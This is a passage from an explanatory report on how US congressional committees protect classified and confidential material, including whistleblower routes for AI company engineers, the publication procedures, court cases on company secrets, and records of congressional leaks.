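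Requiring a witness's lawyer to hold a clearance may also cause trouble, because an AI engineer's lawyer is likely to specialize in employment disputes and may never have held one. If the engineer tells either committee at least 24 hours before appearing that they have no lawyer, the committee will try to find a volunteer. The engineer is not excused from testifying if the committee can't find one.

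Witnesses have some protection from their employers. When the House committee takes a deposition (sworn questioning outside a hearing), the witness may bring two personal lawyers. Government officials and lawyers for anyone else may not attend, so neither the agency nor the AI company could send someone to listen. Both committees can also keep a witness's name confidential. A House witness can request this, but the chair may override the request. The Senate committee keeps the name secret unless its chairman authorizes release.

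### Who else may see the material

The House committee closely controls outsiders' access. Its chair, after consulting the senior minority member, can admit the leaders of other committees and one cleared aide from each party's staff. Other representatives must explain in writing what they want and why they need it. The committee then decides by recorded vote, after considering how sensitive the information is, how likely it is to leak and whether the subject falls within the member's responsibilities. It must first consult the Director of National Intelligence. The Congressional Research Service, in a summary updated two months after the March 2026 amendment, says the chair grants access in both cases. Either the summary is simplified or the amendment changed who decides.

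A representative who gets access must sign an agreement to follow the committee's rules. Any notes stay with the committee, and its security director logs the reader's name, the document and the date. If an agency supplied the information, the committee tells that agency who has received it. These steps make leaks easier to trace, but they also let the executive branch see what Congress is looking into.

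Senators on the Senate intelligence committee and the committee's aides can share classified information with other senators, Senate staff, the House intelligence committee and executive officials without prior approval. The recipient must have a clearance or hold an office that confers access, and must need the information for official purposes. The person sharing it must be doing routine legislative or oversight work. Sharing with most other people requires approval from the chairman and vice chairman, who come from different parties, or from their staff directors. The security director records what the committee gives to other committees and senators.

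Senate committee staff can therefore pass a warning back to the executive branch without a vote. If an engineer told the committee that an intelligence agency was using a faulty model, an aide could call the agency that afternoon to check the claim. The call might get the fault repaired, but it could also help the agency work out who had complained. The House committee allows fewer such disclosures. It can give an inspector general transcripts or documents relevant to an investigation, and it can let an intelligence agency review the transcript of a session that the agency's representative attended. Neither provision would automatically give an agency the record of a private interview with a contractor's employee, though the committee could vote to share it.

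### Lawful routes for a contractor's employee

An AI company's employee who works on a classified project for an intelligence agency can report through an inspector general under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The report must be about an "urgent concern". *Making Lawful Disclosures*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains in general terms that this includes a serious abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. It also includes lying to Congress about such an activity or deliberately withholding an important fact.

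The definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer who discovered that the company had hidden failed tests of a surveillance model could probably report it, but one who simply believed that no AI model should help select military targets probably could not report that belief.

The enacted law gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, instead of the 60 in Goss's bill. The other steps are much the same, although an employee who goes directly to the committees gives notice through the inspector general. This route can stall, but it leaves little doubt that the employee had permission to disclose the classified part.

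The employee can also approach an intelligence committee first, without describing anything classified, and ask for an appointment in its secure offices. The House committee's rules allow its staff to accept classified information and require the committee to treat it as executive session material, which nobody may release without authorization. A committee that already suspects a problem can invite or subpoena the employee. These arrangements protect the information once the committee receives it, but they do not settle the old dispute over whether the employee needs the executive branch's permission to bring it.

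That dispute continues. In February 2026 the Director of National Intelligence's office warned a whistleblower's attorney of legal consequences if the attorney shared a classified complaint with Congress, according to *Gabbard's Office Warns Attorney* (2026), an item from the news aggregator Political Bytes. Democrats on the House intelligence committee argued that the 1998 act supported the whistleblower's position. An AI employee therefore can't safely assume that a cleared lawyer may deliver the papers to Congress.

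The rules for disclosing classified work to Congress are less clear outside the intelligence agencies. If an AI company adapts a model to plan Army supply convoys, for example, its employees can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. A law on defense contractors also protects them from reprisals if they report certain kinds of waste, lawbreaking or danger to a member of Congress or a committee's representative, but that protection does not itself permit them to hand over a classified file. Civil service law goes further for many federal employees. It protects some classified disclosures to Congress if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. A government scientist at the Commerce Department's AI testing center might qualify, but a company engineer working on the same project would not.

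Only people with courier authorization and properly prepared packages may transport classified documents, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *FAQ for Whistleblowers*, a guide archived in 2016. Couriers must coordinate Top Secret and SCI deliveries with their security office, and an approved House or Senate office must receive the documents. An employee who asked the company's security officer to arrange a delivery would reveal the plan to complain. It may be safer to describe the documents in the committee's SCIF and let the committee request them from the agency.

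### Publishing classified information by vote

Most classified material that Congress publishes goes through the executive branch first. On March 24, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee voted to release two transcripts of its 2019 hearings with Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. Atkinson had handled the whistleblower complaint that led to President Trump's first impeachment. One transcript was unclassified. The committee sent the other to the Director of National Intelligence's office for a classification review and received the declassified text on April 10 (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford Releases Transcripts from 2019 Hearings with Former ICIG Michael Atkinson*, 2026).

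Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, said that intelligence agencies too often hide behind overclassification. Legis1 reported that Democrats considered the majority's interest in openness selective. Future witnesses may find that a closed session does not stay closed. More than six years after Atkinson testified, a committee under different control could vote to publish his testimony.

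The committee can also write an unclassified version of its report. On November 17, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee approved the release of an unclassified report on "anomalous health incidents", the unexplained illnesses that American officials overseas have reported. In such a report, a committee investigating a classified AI project could describe what managers knew and concealed while omitting how the model worked.

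Either intelligence committee also has the power to publish classified information that the executive branch wants to keep secret. The Senate's power comes from section 8 of S. Res. 400, the 1976 resolution that created its committee, and the House's from Rule X, clause 11(g). The procedure works as follows:

1. A committee member asks for a vote, and the committee must meet to hold it within five days.
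2. A majority decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the executive branch supplied the information and wants it kept secret, the committee notifies the President. The Senate committee must first notify and consult the majority and minority leaders.
3. The President has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
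4. If the President does not object, the committee may publish. If he does, the full chamber can consider the question in a closed session and then vote in public without revealing the information.

The House committee cannot publish over the President's objection without the House's permission. The Senate can approve or reject publication itself, or return the decision to its committee.

The House committee used the procedure in January 2018 for a memo in which its Republican majority criticized the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump declassified the memo, so the case did not show what happens when a President resists. The committee published the memo four days after the vote.

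The President's right to object might not cover classified documents from an AI company's employee. The right applies to information that the executive branch submitted, and an employee who acted without permission was arguably not submitting the documents on the branch's behalf. A committee could therefore claim that it needed only its own vote. The executive branch would almost certainly disagree, so a cautious committee would notify the President anyway.

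The House can inform more of its members without publishing classified material by meeting in closed session. Any member of the House intelligence committee can ask the committee to bring a matter to the attention of the whole House. If the committee agrees by recorded vote, it considers whether to request a closed session or start the process of public disclosure. A closed session would reveal the secret to hundreds of representatives. That might be justified for a serious failure in a military AI system, but it would be reckless for detailed instructions on exploiting the failure.

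### An example: a call to a representative's office

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has helped adapt a model to summarize intercepted messages for the National Security Agency. She finds that the model sometimes omits threats of violence, and that her company left the failed trials out of its report to the agency. Her evidence includes quotes from the intercepted messages, so it is SCI. She calls her representative, who does not serve on the intelligence committee.

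An aide who answers a whistleblower's call should stop the caller before she describes classified material. The *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a House office that trains staff to work with whistleblowers, tells aides to warn callers against sending classified information through insecure channels. Some members put the warning on their websites. Representative Walberg's online form, for instance, tells people not to submit classified information or use their employer's equipment or working hours to contact the office.

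Even a cleared aide could not hear the details, because they are SCI. The aide can ask who employs the engineer, whether she has a lawyer, whether she has reported the problem elsewhere and whether the law restricts what she can release. The aide should handle even these answers carefully, since the existence of the contract may be classified. If the engineer has already emailed one of the intercepted messages, the aide should not forward it and should call the Office of House Security.

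The office's usual whistleblower procedures do not cover how to store the evidence. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Secure Whistleblower Communications Starter Pack* includes a model security policy for members' offices, but it covers only unclassified information and refers staff to the Office of House Security for classified information. The aide should suggest that the engineer find an experienced lawyer, and can point her to the inspector general or the House intelligence committee. The duties of the committee's oversight subcommittee include receiving whistleblower complaints about waste, fraud and abuse by the intelligence agencies.

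If she follows the inspector general's instructions for reaching the committee, its cleared staff can meet her in its secure offices. A Capitol Police officer guards the entrance and checks who comes in. The staff can write down her account there and keep any documents that arrive through an authorized courier. They may also ask the National Security Agency for its copy of the company's report, so that they can compare the results without her carrying anything.

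The committee's members can then read what she provided. Committee aides can read it too if they have the right clearances and, for the most restricted programs, a need to know. The chair decides whether to open an investigation, after consulting the senior minority member, and can later end it after notifying that member. If the chair isn't interested, the committee might not pursue the material, although the other members can still read it and press for action.

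A whistleblower's own representative has no automatic right to see classified material she has given a committee. He must apply in writing and, if the committee agrees, read the file under its rules and leave his notes behind. The House Code of Official Conduct also forbids members and staff to publicly identify someone who has made a protected disclosure to Congress, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Information Security* (2021) explains. It allows exceptions if the whistleblower consents in writing or has already identified herself, or if two-thirds of a committee votes that naming her is in the public interest.

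The engineer may also have an unmarked test showing that the company's commercial model omits threats from ordinary emails. None of these steps would apply to that test unless it revealed something secret about the agency's version.

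## What protects unclassified material from companies and employees

The engineer's second file, the unmarked test of her company's commercial model, would get much less protection. If she emailed it to her representative's office, the aide who opened it could probably show it to colleagues or an outside expert.

Congress has received unclassified company material before, including internal Facebook documents from Frances Haugen and a complaint about Twitter's security from Peiter Zatko. A committee's obligations to the people behind such a document depend mostly on how the document arrived and on the committee's own rules. They depend less on the contents, so a working cyberattack sent by email can have weaker protection than a routine memo presented at a closed hearing.

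### Executive session evidence in the House

In the House, the strongest general protection is clause 2(k)(7) of Rule XI, which covers evidence and testimony, classified or not, that a committee takes in executive (closed) session. As the Congressional Research Service explains, nobody may release this material or use it in a public session unless the committee votes to authorize it with a majority of its members present.

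If a company described a flaw in its model to a 50-member committee in closed session, the chair could not publish the transcript without a committee vote at a meeting attended by at least 26 members. The majority party could usually win a vote to publish, but members who opposed it would first have a chance to explain the danger.

The rule does not cover everything in a committee's files. Emails to staff, notes of a phone call and answers in a private interview are not executive session evidence just because the public hasn't seen them. The House Armed Services and Intelligence committees treat all classified information as if it had arrived in executive session, but unmarked files do not automatically get this treatment.

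A witness can sometimes bring unclassified evidence under the rule by warning that it may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone. The committee then votes on whether to hear the testimony in closed session, and in some committees two members are enough to hold the vote. An engineer who planned to accuse a named executive of falsifying safety tests could give this warning. The warning is meant to protect the executive's reputation, but if the committee closes the session, all of the testimony becomes executive session evidence, including any dangerous technical detail.

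House committees must, as far as practicable, ask witnesses at open hearings for written statements. They must post the statements online no later than the day after the witness appears, and 24 hours before the appearance if practicable. They may redact a statement to protect the witness's privacy or security, and some committees keep classified or sensitive statements in their own rooms. Even so, if an engineer includes a working jailbreak in her statement, it might be published before she testifies. She should agree with committee staff on what to leave out before she submits anything.

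Committee records eventually go to the National Archives. House Rule VII generally keeps records of closed hearings from the public for 50 years and most other committee records for 30, unless the House or the committee has already released them. Almost any software flaw will be harmless by then, though a method of making a biological weapon may still be dangerous.

### Stricter rules at the intelligence committees

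The House Intelligence Committee goes further than Rule XI. Its members and staff may not reveal information they received in executive session, "whether classified or not," or the substance of any event that the committee closed to the public, including what other members asked. The ban also covers any notes they took and continues after they leave the committee.

The ban also covers the committee's briefings. If an AI company showed the committee an unreleased model, members would have to keep the substance of the briefing confidential, even if the material had no classification marking and the committee had not voted to close the meeting. They could still discuss it with designated members and staff of the Senate intelligence committee and with the leaders of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees, within limits. The committee could also authorize wider disclosure.

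If the committee subpoenas or requests a company document, the chair can protect it as executive session material because of its "sensitivity" or "confidential nature," after consulting the senior minority member. The rule does not clearly cover a file that an employee sends unasked. An aide could solve this by asking the employee to keep the file until the committee requests it in writing.

The committee's rules also require the chair and the senior minority member to consult before releasing any part of a deposition. If either objects in writing, the full committee decides. The minority can force a discussion this way but will probably lose the vote.

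In the Senate, the intelligence committee has its own label for confidential material. Under the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025), information is "committee sensitive" if it concerns the committee's confidential business or proceedings, is in the committee's possession or control, and meets at least one of these conditions:

- someone discussed or presented it in an executive session;
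- it contains the committee's own work product;
- the chairman and vice chairman have designated it as committee sensitive, either themselves or through their staff directors.

The last condition is the most useful for a document that arrives in the mail. However, the two come from different parties, and the vice chairman can refuse the label if he suspects that a company wants it only to hide embarrassing emails.

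Members and aides may not disclose the contents of committee sensitive material outside the committee, even in summary, except on the same terms as classified information. Recipients of unclassified material, however, don't need a clearance. A committee aide could therefore send a company's secret test results to a regulator without asking the company or the chairman.

The storage rule is also looser, since staff can keep unclassified documents outside the committee's SCIF as long as they store them in a way that guards against unauthorized disclosure. A locked cabinet might satisfy this rule, but it would be poor protection for a working method of attacking power-grid software. A member or aide who breaks the disclosure rule can be referred to the Senate's ethics committee.

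### An ordinary committee's rules

Most committees have no comparable system. The *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) cover confidentiality in a single sentence, copied from Senate Rule XXIX. A senator who discloses "the secret or confidential business or proceedings of the Senate," including those of its committees, can be expelled, and an aide who does so can be dismissed and punished for contempt.

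The penalties are severe, but the rule does not define "confidential business." Testimony at a closed hearing would surely qualify. A company memo that arrived by email and went into a shared staff folder might not, unless the committee had decided to treat it as confidential. The rule also does not specify where staff should keep such a memo, whether they must record its arrival, or who may read it.

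The committee can close a hearing to protect trade secrets if a law requires federal officials to keep them confidential. It can also do so if the government obtained them in confidence and must keep them secret to prevent "undue injury" to a company's competitive position, unless the company supplied them when applying for a government benefit. This second ground would probably cover training methods that an AI company had disclosed in confidence. It fits instructions for misusing the company's model less well, because their danger has little to do with competition. For those, the committee would do better to cite national defense.

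A deposition before this committee is private unless the committee specifies otherwise. If a witness works for a corporation, the chair can rule that the corporation's lawyers have a conflict of interest, leaving the witness to rely on a personal lawyer. An engineer could then describe her employer's conduct without its lawyer present. The witness or her lawyer may inspect the transcript, but the deposition rule does not give her a say in whether the committee publishes it.

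The committee has written a specific rule for handling at least one kind of private paper. It places a presidential nominee's tax returns under seal after designated people have reviewed them. It has no similar rule for a company's model tests.

The table compares what the three committees' rules provide for an unmarked report on a dangerous model.

| How the report arrives | House intelligence committee | Senate intelligence committee | Senate Homeland Security committee |
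|---|---|---|---|
| An employee emails it unasked | No clear protection unless the committee acts | Protected if the chairman and vice chairman designate it | No specific rule |
| A company sends it on request | The chair can treat it as executive session material | Protected if the chairman and vice chairman designate it | No specific rule |
| A witness presents it at a closed hearing | Members and staff may not reveal it without authorization | Committee sensitive | Covered by Senate Rule XXIX |

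An employee who can choose among committees would therefore get the most dependable confidentiality from the intelligence committees. But a warning about a commercial chatbot may fall outside those committees' responsibilities.

### "Confidential" stamps and negotiated promises

A company can mark every page it sends to Congress "confidential," but the marking does not bind the committee. Staff learn from it that the company objects to publication, and it may help them identify the sensitive parts. The committee can agree with the marking, publish the page anyway, or decide that the company has marked too much of the material.

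Companies and committees often bargain over how documents will be handled. A company might ask to black out certain lines, to have staff read documents at its lawyers' office without taking copies, or to be notified before the committee publishes anything. Committees have reason to keep their promises, because a company that feels cheated will send later documents more slowly. If a committee broke a promise, a court would be very unlikely to stop publication, because the Constitution protects members' legislative acts from lawsuits.

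A committee's promises also depend on who chairs it. The House will change hands in January 2027, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, is in line to become its chairman, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026). A company that reached an informal understanding with a Republican chair this fall can't be sure a Democratic successor will honor it. A written agreement signed by the senior members of both parties would be safer, though it still wouldn't be enforceable as a commercial contract is.

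Committees sometimes publish company papers deliberately. In July 2020, a House Judiciary subcommittee investigating competition among technology companies authorized the release of internal Facebook emails it had obtained for the investigation, including messages in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram.

Employees' confidentiality agreements don't bind Congress either. Committees maintain that a private contract does not excuse anyone from a subpoena. An engineer who has signed such an agreement may therefore want the committee to subpoena her documents, even if she is eager to provide them. At the House intelligence committee, a subpoena would also let the chair treat the documents as executive session material.

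### Public-records law

A competitor cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get an AI company's secrets from a congressional committee, because the act lets the public request records only from federal agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes Congress. Attempts to get congressional records by other legal means have also failed. In *Judicial Watch v. Schiff* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a suit that relied on a traditional right of access to public records. The plaintiff wanted the House intelligence committee's subpoenas for phone records, and the court held that the Speech or Debate Clause barred the suit.

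This protects documents from outsiders' requests but leaves the committee free to publish them. The protection can also weaken if the committee sends a copy to an agency, because the copy may become an agency record. Courts look for clear signs that Congress meant to keep control. In *Goland v. CIA* (1978), the D.C. Circuit held that the transcript of a closed House hearing still belonged to Congress even though the CIA had a copy. A committee that sends a company's test report to CAISSI for an expert opinion should therefore state in writing that it is keeping control of the report.

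An agency must answer public-records requests, but unlike a congressional committee, it also has legal duties to the company whose information it holds. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies generally must notify a company before releasing information it has marked confidential, so the marking gives more protection at an agency than in Congress. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for agency officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

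An agency offers firmer legal protection than an ordinary committee for a company worried mainly about its competitors. But the Freedom of Information Act does not permit agencies to withhold information from Congress, and companies have had little success in court trying to stop an agency from passing on their secrets.

### Company secrets in the courts

The leading cases first arose at the Federal Trade Commission, which collects large amounts of confidential business information. In the mid-1970s the commission held Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural gas reserves, and a House subcommittee chaired by John Moss, a California Democrat, wanted them. Ashland sued, pointing out that the commission's statute barred it from making trade secrets public.

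In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit refused to stop the FTC from giving Ashland's estimates to a congressional subcommittee. The court reasoned that giving information to Congress was not the same as giving it to the public, and that Ashland had not shown that the subcommittee would necessarily publish the estimates.

Exxon also tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving trade secrets to Congress. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), the same court again held that the ban on public disclosure did not prevent the commission from answering a congressional request. It said that courts must presume committees will use their powers responsibly and with regard for the rights of the people affected. It was also reluctant to let lawsuits slow a legislative investigation.

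*FTC v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1980) concerned the conditions a court could attach when the Federal Trade Commission demanded a company's confidential documents that it might later pass to Congress. The court repeated the presumption that committees behave responsibly. That year Congress amended the commission's statute so that the commission must notify a company immediately when a committee requests information the company has marked confidential. The company can then ask the committee to narrow its request or protect the documents, but it cannot veto the disclosure.

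These decisions mean that an AI company should not count on keeping its secrets from Congress by giving them only to a regulator. But they come from one appeals court and interpret one agency's statute, so a law that expressly restricted what another agency could give Congress might lead to a different result. The presumption of responsible behavior is based on the respect that courts owe Congress, not on evidence of how carefully committees handle company documents.

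A court can do little once a committee has the papers, as an older case shows. In the 1930s, the Federal Communications Commission went through private telegrams for a Senate committee investigating lobbying, and the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst sued. In *Hearst v. Black* (1936), the court that later became the D.C. Circuit thought the mass search was unlawful but held that it had no power to make the committee return the messages or stop using them.

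*Brown & Williamson v. Williams* (1995) is the case closest to the situation of an AI company employee. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. Some reached a House subcommittee investigating the industry. The company subpoenaed two subcommittee members, Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden, to get the documents back and learn where they came from.

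The D.C. Circuit upheld a decision to quash the subpoenas. It reasoned that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the congressmen because they had obtained the documents for a legislative investigation. Forcing them to hand over the papers would reveal what Congress was examining and distract members from their work. The company argued that the papers were stolen, but the court found this irrelevant because nobody had shown that the congressmen took part in the theft.

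If an engineer copied her company's test results and gave them to a committee, the company would therefore have little chance of forcing the committee to return them, but it could still take action against the engineer. The ruling did not protect Williams, who faced a lawsuit in Kentucky over the documents. Whether an AI company's employee would be better protected depends on the whistleblower law that covers her, and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would help only if Congress passed it.

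### The Mythos demonstration

In 2026, members of a congressional committee attended a closed demonstration of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and the committee's chair then described it to the press. The chair did not necessarily break a confidence, because a demonstration is normally a briefing. Organizers can close a briefing by inviting only certain people, without the committee voting to go into executive session.

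House Rule XI protects evidence from an executive session, so it would not normally prevent a representative from describing a briefing. The broader Senate Rule XXIX covers "confidential business," but someone would still have to show that the committee had treated the demonstration as confidential. The comments were probably permissible unless the committee had its own stricter rule or the chair had promised confidentiality.

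The House intelligence committee is different because its ban on revealing the substance of closed events covers briefings, so its chair would need authorization to describe such a demonstration. A company that plans to show an ordinary committee something dangerous should agree with the committee beforehand on what members may say in public. For example, members could be allowed to describe the kinds of task the model completed but not the flaws it exploited or the prompts the presenters used.

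### The Huang interview

On December 1, 2026, two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, including about the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. According to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), members who attended told reporters that evening much of what he had said. The next day, ABC News published further accounts from members of both parties and reported that the committees expected to release the transcript soon.

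They published a redacted version on December 4, which NPR said was 253 pages long. It covered Huang's private life, his habit of deleting messages, and some of Nvidia's business dealings, such as its 2025 decision to put the customer, Megaspeed, on a "no sell" list. Much of this was already familiar, partly because Huang had answered similar questions at a public Senate hearing on December 3.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes the House session as a transcribed interview under oath before the chairmen and senior minority members of both committees. A transcribed interview is private questioning recorded word for word. It is not a formal hearing, though some news reports called the session one. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang tells lawmakers he did not believe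 Alice Huang was* (2026), the questions covered only unclassified information.

The attendance fits that description. Boggs and St. George (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang faces lawmakers, denies providing sensitive information to alleged spy* that Democrats protested being excluded from the interview. The senior Democrats were present, so the complaint presumably concerned other members. The committees could not normally have kept those members out of a formal hearing, even a closed one, without a vote of the whole House.

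The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) adopt clause 2 of House Rule XI, including its protection for executive session evidence. That protection would have applied if the committee had taken Huang's testimony in executive session or agreed to treat it that way. Neither committee's announcement mentions such a decision or a vote to release the transcript. The two chairmen, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, released the transcript together. The release was authorized, and the rule on executive session evidence probably did not require a vote.

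Without a rule or agreement that made the interview confidential, the members who spoke to reporters on December 1 were free to describe it, though speaking before the official release makes their comments look more like a leak. If the committees had promised Huang that members would stay silent until the transcript came out, the comments would have broken that promise, but perhaps no House rule.

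The chairmen also controlled how the public first saw the transcript. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights 13 points in the chairmen's own words, including that Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times. Because the committees also released the full transcript, readers could check those descriptions against his answers. An AI engineer whose interview was released only in selected excerpts would not have that protection.

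Huang is a powerful executive with lawyers and a large press office, and the committees were investigating his conduct. A whistleblower would have more to lose from the same treatment. The House Code of Official Conduct would restrict members from publicly identifying her, but a detailed account of her answers might still identify her to her employer. Before agreeing to a transcribed interview, she should ask who may attend, whether members may discuss it afterward and who decides on publication. If her testimony would contain hazardous detail, a properly closed hearing would protect it better than an interview, even though more members could attend.

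### Hawley's request to OpenAI

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is seeking OpenAI's records on the break-in at Hugging Face. The records are internal company papers, so most are probably unclassified, but they could include a step-by-step account of the attack.

Some of the records may also describe weaknesses in Hugging Face's network. OpenAI would then be handing over another company's secrets, and Hugging Face might have no part in negotiating how the Senate protects them. Hugging Face could ask the subcommittee for confidential treatment, but neither company could compel the subcommittee to grant it.

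Senate Rule XXIX covers the confidential business of subcommittees as well as full committees. If Hawley's subcommittee took testimony about the attack in a closed session, a senator or aide who revealed it without permission would break the rule. The rule's protection would be much less certain if OpenAI sent a folder of emails and logs with a cover letter asking for confidentiality. Senators might reasonably argue that they had never agreed to the request and so could quote the emails at a public hearing.

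OpenAI can best set conditions before it delivers anything. It could offer the emails that show what managers knew and when, and let a few technically qualified staff inspect the attack logs without copying them. Hawley might accept, or he might suspect the company of hiding evidence and demand everything. He is a member of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose chair can issue a subpoena after giving the senior minority member 72 hours' notice, not counting weekends, or without waiting if the matter is urgent.

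If the subcommittee later decided to publish the emails, OpenAI might be embarrassed, but there would be no breach. An aide who secretly gave a reporter logs that the subcommittee had agreed to keep confidential would be leaking them, even if they contained nothing dangerous. Officially publishing the attack method could do far more damage than leaking a harmless email, but neither Rule XI nor Rule XXIX forbids a committee from publishing it.

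## How often Congress leaks, compared with the executive branch

A leak is a disclosure by someone who was allowed to see material but not to share it. Leakers usually hide what they did, and reporters protect them. Most published figures therefore count news stories or agencies' complaints, which show roughly how much leaked but seldom who leaked it. These figures also cover only government secrets, not company secrets or unmarked test reports.

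### What the counts measure

When an agency finds its classified information in the press, it can ask the Justice Department to investigate. In 1986, seven agencies reported 144 unauthorized disclosures and referred 48 of them to the department. In 1987, eleven agencies reported 177 and referred 53. The second total covers four more agencies, and the average per agency fell from about 21 to 16, so leaks did not necessarily increase. According to the Justice Department, referrals averaged 39 a year under President Obama, then rose to 120 in 2017 and fell to 88 in 2018. These numbers depend partly on how readily agencies report leaks, and they don't show whether the leaker worked for an agency or for Congress.

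Republicans on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counted news stories instead. According to The Washington Times (2017), their 2017 report covered the period from President Trump's inauguration on January 20 to May 25. It identified 125 articles containing high-profile leaks, about one a day, which it put at seven times the rate in the same months under the two previous administrations. According to Next TV's *GOP Report Recommends Investigating Leaked Stories*, 78 of the stories were about the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The other 47 still exceed the roughly 18 stories of all kinds that the sevenfold comparison implies for the earlier periods, so the Russia investigation explains much of the increase but probably not all of it.

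The Senate count mixed classified information with other sensitive material, such as private statements. The stories cited anonymous current and former officials of almost every kind, so the total can't be divided between the branches.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), whose members came from both branches and included John Deutch, a former CIA director. According to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), the commission found that leaks had become "almost routine" and recommended classifying less, so that people would take the remaining secrets seriously. This finding covered the government as a whole and did not measure how often Congress leaks.

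### What officials say about each other

The best evidence in Congress's favor comes from the intelligence officials who share secrets with it. *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, a study by L. Britt Snider that the CIA published in 1997, drew on interviews with more than 50 people from Congress, the intelligence agencies and the rest of the executive branch. The intelligence officials gave Congress "high marks" for protecting what it received. Apart from a few well-known and rather old cases, none of them could name a secret that a member or aide had compromised. Nobody thought leaks were serious enough to justify sharing less.

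Snider had been a lawyer for the Senate intelligence committee, and the agencies depended on such committees for their budgets, so both had some reason to judge Congress generously. But he interviewed officials off the record, which made it easier for them to complain, and they did complain about many other things. A more serious problem is that leakers in both branches were rarely identified, as Snider also found. One congressional aide compared leaking to driving on a freeway where the police never write tickets. Officials may therefore know of few cases simply because they don't know who was responsible for the leaks.

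The officials were also more cautious than their praise suggests. Some said that analysts were more guarded when they briefed Congress. One CIA analyst had a report that a foreign government might be developing weapons of mass destruction. He expected it to reach the press if he gave it to the members most interested in it, but worried that people would later accuse him of hiding it if he didn't. An intelligence committee soon requested a briefing that included the report, so he did not have to decide.

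Clark (2010), in *A New Era of Openness?*, likewise wrote that the intelligence committees keep secret what they receive, but she cited a later book by Snider, so her statement adds little independent support. She also noted that there is no public data on what the committees receive, so nobody can calculate what fraction of it leaks.

Executive officials have sometimes complained about leaks from their own branch. George Tenet, who directed the CIA under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, said it "leaks like a sieve," according to Democracy Now!'s *Move to Make It a Felony to Leak Confidential Docs to Journalists*. *The Problem of Leaks*, a paper in the CIA's files, lists influencing executive policy as one of the main reasons people give information to reporters. An official who is losing an internal policy argument can leak intelligence that supports his side.

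In the mid-1980s the two branches openly accused each other of leaking. In November 1985 CIA director William Casey wrote a letter blaming the intelligence committees for a news story about covert action, and someone leaked the letter. The Senate's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1990) maintains that the story relied on material the committees had never possessed, but the accusation remained useful in political debate.

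Dave Durenberger, the Senate committee's chairman, replied in a speech the following April. Although he was a Republican, like President Reagan, he blamed mainly executive officials, Engelberg (1986) reported in *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*. His example was a column by Rowland Evans and Robert Novak that quoted a classified CIA report on the difficulty of checking whether the Soviet Union was obeying arms treaties. Durenberger said the disclosure helped one side of a dispute within the administration before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He made a similar charge that September, according to Connell (1986), in *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks*.

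Evans and Novak argued the opposite in *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*. They described how press reports of a CIA briefing to the Senate committee revealed that the United States knew of a secret Indian proposal to attack a Pakistani nuclear facility. India investigated how the Americans had found out, and broke up a French intelligence ring in the process. The story shows how much damage a leak can do abroad, but it doesn't establish that a senator or aide was responsible, since CIA officials also knew what they had said at the briefing. Evans and Novak's own column had also benefited from leaks.

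### The main congressional cases

In 1975 the House set up a committee under Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, to investigate abuses by the intelligence agencies. Its leaks soon embarrassed its own members. A Republican colleague demanded that Pike stop them. Pike asked whether the colleague recommended lie detector tests and admitted, according to Time, that he did not know where the leaks came from.

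In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the committee's final report until the President had cleared it. Within weeks the *Village Voice*, a New York newspaper, published large parts of it. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, had supplied the text. He refused to name his source, and House investigators never identified that person. The CIA had also received a draft to review, so the leak may have come from outside Congress.

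Both chambers then created permanent intelligence committees, mainly because the investigations had shown how little Congress supervised the agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House's 1977 resolution also ordered its ethics committee to investigate unauthorized disclosures from the new intelligence committee.

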